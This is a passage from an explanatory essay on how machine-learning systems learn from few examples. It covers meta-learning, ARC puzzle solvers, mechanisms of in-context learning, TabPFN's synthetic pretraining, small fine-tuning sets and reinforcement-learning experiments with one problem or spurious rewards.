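Finn and colleagues illustrate the method with sine waves. Each task is a wave with its own height (0.1 to 5) and horizontal shift, and the model is given a few points on the curve and must predict the rest. After MAML training, a small network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all of the points lay in one half of the input range, it could predict the shape of the other half. A network trained on all the waves in the ordinary way could not adapt from so few points, because the same input calls for a different output in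 each task.

Five points are enough because the model has learned from thousands of earlier waves to expect a wave of this kind, so only the height and the shift remain unknown. If the five points came from a straight line, that expectation would presumably mislead the model. Finn and colleagues tested the model on held-out tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, as the method assumes.

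On images, MAML did about as well as prototypical networks after similar training. In 5-way 1-shot tests, it scored 98.7% on Omniglot and 48.7% on miniImageNet.

### A good representation does most of the work

Later work suggests that training in episodes matters less than it seemed to. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead trained an ordinary classifier on all 64 miniImageNet training classes at once. They then removed its last layer, fixed the remaining parameters, and used the output as an embedding. For each test episode, they fitted a standard linear classifier to the embeddings of the support images.

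Tian and colleagues' network scored 62.0% with one example per class and 79.6% with five. Much of the improvement over the original MAML and prototypical networks probably comes from using a larger network. MetaOptNet, a refinement of MAML, is a fairer comparison because it used the same type of network, and it scored 62.6% and 78.6%. When Tian and colleagues trained a second copy of their network partly to match the first one's outputs, the scores rose to 64.8% and 82.1%, higher than any meta-learning method in their comparison. Embeddings trained without labels did about as well as those trained with labels.

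The ability to learn from one photograph therefore came mainly from training on the 38,400 earlier photographs. Whether that training imitated the few-shot test mattered little. Pretraining a language model works in much the same way on a far larger scale.

### ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, makes it harder to rely on earlier examples because each puzzle has its own hidden rule. A solver has to infer the rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and then apply it to a new grid. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes grids of up to 30 × 30 squares in ten colours. One rule is to shrink the large object and give it the colour of the scattered dots. A solver has two attempts to get every square right. The first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. The harder ARC-AGI-2,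 whose rules combine several steps, followed in 2025.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe a system called CompressARC that trains on nothing except the puzzle in front of it. It begins each puzzle with a small network of 76,000 random parameters and adjustable random noise as the network's input. The network turns the noise into a prediction of every grid in the puzzle, including the missing answer. Gradient descent then adjusts both the network and the noise to reduce a sum:

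L = bits needed to specify the input + bits needed to correct the known grids

This approximates the total description length that a Bayesian learner minimises. The missing grid adds nothing to the sum, so the system can fill it in with anything. The hope is that a short description of the rest of the puzzle will also produce the right answer.

In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 steps the network reproduced the dividing lines, and after 350 it had the right colours in the outer boxes. By the end, only four of the input's 18 components held information. They recorded where the lines were and which colour went with each direction, roughly as a person would summarise the puzzle.

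CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each. A standard image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%. The difference comes partly from the compression method and partly from an architecture Liao and Gu designed by hand for these puzzles. The architecture treats colours as interchangeable, gives rotated or reflected puzzles equivalent answers, and includes operations such as shifting everything by one square. Liao and Gu used the ARC training puzzles to guide this design, so some information from other puzzles entered the system through its designers. The architecture also explains the system's failures. For example, CompressARC can extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

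### Learning from a thousand puzzles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, trained a network with 27 million parameters from scratch on about a thousand examples. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) works on a puzzle by repeatedly revising two internal states, a fast one, z_L, and a slow one, z_H:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)  at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)  once every T steps

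Here *x* is the puzzle. The network computes its answer from the slow state and can rerun the whole process to improve it. Reusing the same parameters this way lets a small network carry out a long calculation.

A training set of a thousand puzzles, each with four pairs of full-sized grids, would contain about 7 million coloured squares, less than a millionth of the number of tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wang and colleagues enlarged the training set by rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring the puzzles. For each test puzzle, HRM attempted 1,000 altered versions, reversed the alterations, and submitted the two most common answers. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. HRM learns from the extra examples that colours and orientation are usually arbitrary, which is much the same knowledge that is built into CompressARC's architecture.

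HRM's training data also included the demonstration pairs from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to those puzzles. The network receives each grid with a learned label for its puzzle, so HRM would need more training before it could attempt a new one. Liao and Gu report that in an experiment by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, a version trained only on the evaluation puzzles scored 31%. Around three quarters of HRM's score therefore didn't depend on the separate training puzzles, which makes HRM more similar to CompressARC than one might expect from its thousand examples.

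*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that later analyses attribute HRM's gains largely to recurrence, the repeated use of the same network, and less to its two-speed hierarchy. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) provides good evidence for this with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network that updates both states. TRM has only 7 million parameters but scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

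Recursion may contribute less to the Tiny Recursive Model's (TRM's) performance than the name suggests. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) finds that TRM's recursion is fairly shallow in practice, and that the model depends heavily on the puzzle labels and on voting over altered versions of each puzzle.

### Comparison with frontier models

When HRM appeared, it outscored several much larger language models. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark's second version, lists OpenAI's o3-mini at 34.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at 21.2% on ARC-AGI-1 in May 2025. No listed model exceeded 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

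The small systems also did badly on ARC-AGI-2. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports 5% for HRM, and ARC Prize gives about 4% for CompressARC. According to the launch paper, scores below 5% should not be given much weight, so of the three, only TRM's 8% is clearly meaningful. Large models have since improved a great deal. In June 2026 the highest score in LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2* ranking was 85%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and later models may well have passed it.

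| System | Parameters | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The test puzzle alone | 20% | About 4% | Liao and Gu; ARC Prize |
| HRM | 27 million | About 1,000 examples, augmented | 40.3% | 5% | Wang and colleagues; *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* |
| TRM | 7 million | About 1,000 examples, augmented | 45% | 8% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
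| OpenAI o3, high setting (2024) | Not published | Internet-scale corpus | 87.5% | – | Liao and Gu |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Not published | Not published | – | 85% | LLM Stats |

The comparison is slightly loose because the systems took different sets of puzzles, but the gap on ARC-AGI-2 is far too large for that difference to explain. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same grids and colours as before, so a hand-built prior should be most useful there. But its rules are more complicated, and knowing that colours are interchangeable doesn't help much in working out a rule with several interacting steps.

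GPT-5.5 also appears to do better than the average person on ARC-AGI-2. Estimates of people's average score range from about 53%, in a forum post titled *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, to about 75%, in the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

### Beyond narrow domains

A small dataset can be enough when designers know the structure of a domain and can build it into the system. For handwriting, that structure is how a pen moves, and for ARC it includes the symmetries of a coloured grid, which take only a few lines to state. Liao and Gu suggest that compression could help in other fields with little data, such as drug discovery and protein design. This seems plausible where the relevant physics is well understood, but their experiments cover only puzzles.

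Language offers far fewer such shortcuts. Recolouring an ARC puzzle preserves its logic, but swapping "landlord" and "tenant" throughout a contract changes the contract's meaning. A model also cannot learn arbitrary facts from symmetries.

None of these systems appears to have become a general-purpose assistant or learned to do professional work from its small dataset. There is little evidence about language. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), which reviews many successors to HRM and TRM, mentions only one language-modelling experiment, which compared a two-speed network with a plainer looped one. HRM-Text, a compact language model, is probably the closest to a successful transfer. It is good at mathematics but has limited factual memory.

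## How language models learn from examples in the prompt

The systems in the last section were each built for one kind of task, such as telling characters apart or solving grid puzzles. A language model takes its examples as ordinary text, so the same model can translate in one prompt and do arithmetic in the next. The study that introduced GPT-3 measured how much the examples help.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, less than a hundredth of the corpus behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models ranged from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and the largest was GPT-3. The usual practice at the time was to fine-tune a model on thousands of examples of each task. Brown and colleagues instead left the parameters alone and compared three kinds of prompt:

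- **Zero-shot:** an instruction and no examples.
- **One-shot:** an instruction and one example.
- **Few-shot:** as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, because the prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a text) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
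| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |

The examples helped GPT-3 a lot on WebQuestions and hardly at all on HellaSwag. The examples don't normally contain the answers to the test questions, so GPT-3 must already have had much of the knowledge that WebQuestions tests. Brown and colleagues suggest that the model was unfamiliar with the style of the questions or answers. On LAMBADA, the examples show that the answer should be exactly one word, which isn't clear from the passage alone.

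Larger models also made better use of examples. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy. On LAMBADA, the few-shot prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. This difference was not due to the amount of training data, which was the same for all eight models.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one from its training data. If it only recognises tasks, a few examples will be enough only for tasks that the training data already covers. Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms, which support somewhat different answers.

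### Finding a match and copying what followed

A Transformer has many attention heads, arranged in layers. At each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings forward information from those with high weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can continue a pattern:

1. At every token, the first head stores information about the token just before it.
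2. The second head, called an induction head, finds an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token.
3. The induction head makes that earlier token more likely as the next prediction.

If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for instance, a model with induction heads gets better at completing "Durs" with "leys" once the name has appeared. It also gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence that was not in the model's training data.

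Olsson and colleagues measured how much better their models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The advantage grew abruptly from about 0.2 bits or less to about 0.6 bits between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change, as expected, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single head could also use the preceding token, the advantage grew abruptly in one-layer models too.

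Disabling induction heads in small models made only of attention layers removed almost all of the advantage. This is strong evidence that the heads produce the advantage in those models, but Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models. Literal copying can't produce "five green lamps" from `lamps*5/green`, because the word "five" appears nowhere in the prompt. The researchers suggest that similar heads in large models match tokens by meaning or role as well as by identity.

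In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that a different group of heads matters more for few-shot tasks. These heads produce a function vector, a list of numbers that represents a whole task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the model's internal calculation can make the model perform the task without examples.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples. They replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Next they disabled different groups of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

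Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads had about as little effect as disabling randomly chosen heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact. Some heads do both jobs to some degree, and earlier studies had not separated the two groups.

The two papers also measured different things. Induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads on the advantage at the 500th token, but less on few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues therefore seem to have explained how models use repetition in long texts, but not most of how larger models learn a task from examples. Induction heads may still be a useful step towards function-vector heads, since many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training and no function-vector heads became induction heads.

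### Inferring the task

A second account concerns what the examples tell the model. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and format. To predict its next token well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. A prompt containing several examples of one task gives the model the same sort of evidence:

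P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum covers every task to which the model gives some probability. For example, the prompt might be "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". If the model initially gives a 20% probability to a list of nationalities and 80% to a list of occupations, and each completed example is ten times as likely in a list of nationalities as in a list of occupations, the odds for nationalities go from 1:4 to 10:4 after Einstein and 100:4 after Gandhi. The probability therefore rises from 20% to 71% and then 96%. The examples only determine which association the model uses, and it answers "Polish" because it already associates Curie with Poland.

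Xie and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each document used one of five sets of rules for which tokens tend to follow others. Small Transformers trained on this corpus could learn from examples in a prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With the smallest vocabulary, a 12-layer model reached 81% accuracy and a 16-layer model 85%, although both had the same loss on held-out text.

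This corpus was over three million times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, so in-context learning itself doesn't require trillions of tokens, but it did require variety. The models failed to learn from examples when all their training documents followed a single set of rules, or when the training tokens followed one another at random. They also failed when the prompt used a set of rules that was not among the five. On this evidence, models can use in-context learning to select a task from training but not to learn a new one.

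Real models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. A learner that treats its examples as interchangeable should give the same answer whatever their order, but in Xie and colleagues' own experiment, reordering four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 points. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites another test, based on the martingale property. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule and the order of the data carries no information, its current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it could make after the next observation, weighted by how likely it considers each observation. Language models violated this condition. The Bayesian account is still a useful approximation of what examples do, but it is probably wrong as an exact description of the calculation.

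### Gradient descent within a prompt

A third account treats in-context learning as a small training run that takes place while the model processes the prompt. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied linear regression, in which the learner must find a table of numbers *W* such that y = Wx. One step of gradient descent on *N* examples changes *W* by:

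ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

Here the x_i are the example inputs, the y_i are their answers, and η is the step size. If *W* starts at zero, the prediction for a new input *x* after one step is:

ŷ = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x)

The product x_i · x measures how closely an example's input aligns with the new one. The prediction is therefore a sum of the example answers, weighted by this similarity. A simplified attention layer can calculate this sum exactly. For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the answer at x = 3. The sum is 2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3 = 30. Dividing a step size of 0.4 by the number of examples, two, gives 0.2, so the prediction is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is correct for the rule "double it". The network's parameters do not change, because *W* exists only implicitly in the calculation.

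Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training would actually produce such a layer. Each training task used a new random rule and included ten examples, with ten numbers per input. The trained layer's predictions matched a step of gradient descent almost perfectly, and its parameters matched the ones they had worked out by hand. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the shape of the error curve. The division between slow training and quick adaptation resembles the one in MAML.

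Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) give good reasons for caution in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. The regression networks trained only on sequences of regression examples, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The hand-built solution would also need more than 99.99% of the entries in some parameter tables to be zero, and the tables in Meta's language model LLaMA-7B are far less sparse.

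The effect of example order is also evidence against this account. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues reordered eight examples in a news-sorting task. In-context learning and actual gradient descent on the same examples also changed the model's output in different ways. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence of the two in real language models remains an open hypothesis.

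*From Few-Shot Learning to Data-Efficient Intelligence* (Wang, 2026) summarises a more recent proof that in-context learning in Transformers can represent the algorithms of classical meta-learning methods. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on text finds them.

The accounts are partly compatible, because Bayesian inference describes which answer a good learner should give, while attention heads and gradient steps describe how a network might calculate it. In each account, earlier training has to produce what the model uses to learn from the prompt, whether that is a matching circuit, a set of known tasks or a suitable step size.

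### What the training data must contain

Two properties of ordinary text seem to help this machinery develop. Text is bursty, meaning that a rare word tends to appear several times in one document and then not for a long while. It also has a long tail, with a few very common words and many rare ones. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested the effects of both properties using handwritten characters from Omniglot.

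Each training sequence contained eight labelled characters and a ninth for the model to label. In bursty sequences, the ninth character's class appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could find the label in the sequence. In other sequences, the characters were selected at random, and the model had to remember each character's label. The researchers then tested the models on new characters with temporary labels, which the models could learn only from the examples in the sequence.

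Models learned better from the examples when more of the training sequences were bursty. Increasing the number of training classes from 100 to 1,600 also helped, probably because memorising so many labels is harder than looking them up in the sequence. Models that relied more on the sequence usually remembered fewer labels. When some classes were common and many were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural language, a model could both use the sequence and remember labels fairly well.

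In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many different tasks a model needs during pretraining. Each task was a linear rule with eight unknown numbers, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. They trained Transformers on pools of two to about a million tasks, keeping the total number of training sequences the same.

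With a small pool of training tasks, the model behaved as if those tasks were the only ones possible. Given examples of a new rule, it answered with a mixture of old rules and did badly. Once the pool exceeded about 16,000 (2^14) tasks, the model came close to ridge regression, a standard method that works for any rule of this kind, and could learn rules that had never appeared in training.

This helps explain why Xie and colleagues' models failed on new rules, since five sets of rules provide very little variety. The figure of 16,000 applies only to this regression problem and does not transfer directly to language. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes other experiments in which Transformers generalised to kinds of function absent from their training. A model trained on few tasks can apparently only recognise those tasks, but training on enough different tasks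 can produce a more general method.

### TabPFN: broad training without human data

If variety is what matters, the training data doesn't have to come from people. TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, is a good test of this. Someone might give it a table of 500 patients that records who had a stroke, and ask it to predict the same for 50 more. The 500 complete rows serve as the examples in the prompt. Andrew Ng had doubted that pretraining would help with tables, because tables from different fields have so little in common.

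Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, avoided the problem by training on artificial tables. A program makes each one as follows:

1. It chooses the size of the table and draws a random network of causes and effects.
2. It gives each link a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds some noise.
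3. It feeds random numbers into the start of the network and calculates everything that follows from them, once for each row.
4. It picks some points in the network as columns and one as the column to predict.
5. It may then distort the values, round them or delete some, as happens in real tables.

During training, TabPFN receives complete rows from a program-generated table and predicts the hidden values in the other rows, much as a language model predicts the next token. The trained model approximates Bayesian prediction, and the program that generates the tables defines the prior.

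Each TabPFN model trained on around 130 million artificial tables, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. Its main competitor, CatBoost, builds a large set of decision trees from scratch for each dataset. On a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification and CatBoost 0.752. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed competitors given four hours of tuning. On a new dataset, it matched CatBoost's accuracy at default settings with half as many training rows.

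None of the training tables were real, but Hollmann and colleagues chose the settings of the table-making program by checking which ones worked best on a separate collection of real datasets. A little information from real tables therefore reached the system, and as with CompressARC, some knowledge of the domain came from the designers.

Later versions handle much larger tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the company Prior Labs, describes a model that accepts up to a million rows. With its default settings, it beat carefully tuned decision-tree methods in at least 80% of comparisons on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. It has only about 53 million parameters for classification, but it was trained on more than 8 trillion tokens, all synthetic. The Korean language model A.X K2 was trained on a similar number, 8.2 trillion, though table tokens and text tokens are not equivalent.

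Other developers have had similar success. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Google's TabFM was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, and Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* reports that the model consistently outperforms heavily tuned conventional methods. But *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods do as well as tabular foundation models on medical data.

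TabPFN's improvements also depend on what the artificial tables contain. An earlier version, TabPFN-2.5, struggled with rapidly oscillating patterns. TabPFN-3 handles them well because Prior Labs improved how its table-making program generates them. The company also added tables with spatial structure, tables that change over time, and tasks that require extrapolation beyond the given rows. Training on 130 million tables evidently did not produce a method that could learn every kind of pattern.

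Tables suit synthetic training data because a program can generate a wide range of plausible ones. The basic TabPFN treats columns of ages and prices as numbers, so it needs no facts about the world. A language model has to learn what words mean, and no comparably short program generates English along with the facts people express in it. Synthetic data may still supply part of a language model's training, and some researchers have trained models on artificial grids before training them on text.

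### Learning a language from a book

Translating a new language from a grammar book is a much harder test of learning from a prompt. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested language models on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in eastern Indonesia and almost no presence on the web. They gave the models material from a grammar book, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences.

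Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short character sequences it shared with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google later reported results close to that person's with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose prompt could hold the whole book.

Nearly all of the models' benefit from the grammar book came from its translated example sentences, and its explanations added little or nothing. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* by separating the two. Fine-tuning a small translation model on the example sentences worked about as well.

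These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and current models may make better use of grammatical explanations. Even so, the models tested had learned English, and how to translate, from their pretraining data.

### Very long prompts and lasting memory

GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens restricted it to a few dozen examples, but later models can take far more. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples and found large gains on many tasks, although accuracy on some eventually levelled off or fell. For tables, *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the number of examples. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3 stayed ahead of its competitors as the number of example rows increased from 100,000 to a million. In-context learning can therefore use large datasets, and for difficult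 tasks it often needs more than a handful of examples.

Long prompts require a lot of computation and memory, however. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that in-context learning moves the computation of training to the time of prediction, and that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of rows. Ten times as many examples therefore require about a hundred times as much of this computation. Developers can reuse the intermediate results for later predictions, but storing them takes memory. For a million rows, TabPFN-3's saved results take up about 7 gigabytes for each of the eight copies it runs by default, whereas its parameters would fit in about a fifth of a gigabyte.

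What the model learned exists only in the prompt and these intermediate results. If nobody saves them when the session ends, the next session starts with the same parameters, and the model knows no more Kalamang than it did at the beginning. A program can save the examples or notes, including notes from repeated attempts at a task, and put them into every new prompt. But the model has to process them again each time, unlike a person who has learned a language and no longer needs the book.

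In-context learning therefore supports claim (a) for tasks that earlier training has prepared a model to learn, but it does not support claim (c). TabPFN makes human data unnecessary for one kind of task, but it had to train on 130 million datasets before it could learn from a small one. Its success suggests that developers could replace some human text with varied artificial data, at least for general skills. They still have to change the model's parameters to make a new skill last beyond the prompt.

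## Learning new skills after pretraining

Some of the best-known attempts to give a pretrained model a lasting new skill used only about a thousand worked answers, and one used a single mathematics problem. If those examples taught the skill, the results are strong evidence for claim (a), that a pretrained model needs only a few examples to take on a new task. But the examples may have mostly brought out an ability the model already had, in which case learning a skill it lacks could still take a great deal of data.

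### Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers. Most came from question-and-answer forums and how-to sites, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion in LLaMA's pretraining data. People then compared answers from the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of commercial chatbots on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

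Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. One of their side experiments fits this conclusion well. The 1,000 fine-tuning examples contained no multi-turn conversations, and 45.2% of the model's replies in such conversations were excellent. Adding 30 example dialogues raised this to 76.1%.

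Mathematics is a harder test because a better style doesn't by itself produce a right answer. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model. *LIMO* trained it on 817 problems with long worked solutions, and *s1* trained it on 1,000.

| Test | LIMO: before | LIMO: after | s1: before | s1: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
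| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.5% | 57.1% | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 79.4% | 94.8% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | – | – | 49.0% | 59.6% |

The two "before" columns describe the same model, so their differences come from how the researchers ran the tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The final s1 scores also depend on a program that adds the word "Wait" when the model tries to stop answering, after which the model often finds a mistake. Without it, s1 scored 50.0% on AIME.

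Careful selection of training problems accounted for much of s1's performance. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 problems and picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% on AIME, only one problem better than training on the chosen 1,000, while a random 1,000 gave 36.7%. But a Google model, Gemini, wrote the worked solutions for s1, and Ye and colleagues used other models to filter LIMO's problems from a far larger pool. Both small datasets therefore relied heavily on other models' pretraining.

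Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size on their examples, and it scored only around 10% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer one. The fine-tuning data were identical, so the difference must come from what the two models had learned earlier. Ye and colleagues credit the newer model's pretraining, which included more and better mathematics. Alibaba had also fine-tuned the newer model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on more than a million examples before the team added its 817.

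### How reinforcement learning works

Fine-tuning requires someone to supply a good answer, whereas reinforcement learning only requires a program or a person to score the model's own attempts, called rollouts. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation):

1. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same problem.
2. A program gives each one a reward *r*, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
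3. The program compares each reward with the group's average: A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r), where std is the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make rollouts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

If two of eight rollouts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

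For reinforcement learning to teach a model a skill, the model must already succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 500 has a 99% chance. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, even a group of 500 has only a 0.05% chance. Developers can get around this by giving partial credit, starting with easier problems, or first fine-tuning the model on demonstrations by people who can do the task.

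The method also extracts little information from each attempt. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long, and it averages about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time. A worked solution, by contrast, gives the model something to learn from at every token.

### One problem, and wrong rewards

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the number of training problems to one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained further on mathematics. The problem concerned wind pressure on a sail. The model could already do most of it, and the hard step was finding the cube root of 2,048.

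Training on a single problem raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. That matched training on about 1,200 problems. The model soon got the training problem right nearly every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand further steps. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts each, so training on the single example took over a million rollouts.

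A large part of the gain came from formatting. When Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded the model only for presenting its answer in the required form, whether or not the answer was correct, MATH-500 accuracy still rose to 65.0%. So about 29 of the 38 points came without any information about mathematics. The example itself accounted for the remaining 8.6 points.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of correct, incorrect and random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by 24.1, and assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4. The same incorrect and random rewards gave little or no benefit to Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

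The faulty rewards seem to help by reinforcing a habit Qwen had already learned. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, although it cannot run it, and it is more accurate when it writes code. Training with the faulty rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards can do this because GRPO limits how far each update may change the model, and the limit favours outputs that are already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards stopped helping.

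Some of the gain may also come from memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of them word for word. It completed none of the test problems published after its release. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen before, only correct rewards helped.

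These results make it hard to read the one-problem experiment as evidence that a model can learn mathematics from one problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained on ordinary amounts of data. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models better at finding, on the first try, solutions they could already reach.

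Reinforcement learning can also give a model new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues used it to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, and the model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original failed at in any number of attempts. Their training set had about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. So far, the evidence for new abilities comes from a large and varied set of problems, while the evidence from tiny sets mostly concerns abilities the model already had.

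### What the laboratories buy

If a thousand examples were enough for any skill, the leading laboratories could save a lot of money. In the June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year selling them expert data. Companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write template market research. The experts also write rubrics, which are marking schemes that let a model grade work with no single right answer. Others build practice environments, where a model attempts a task and gets a score.

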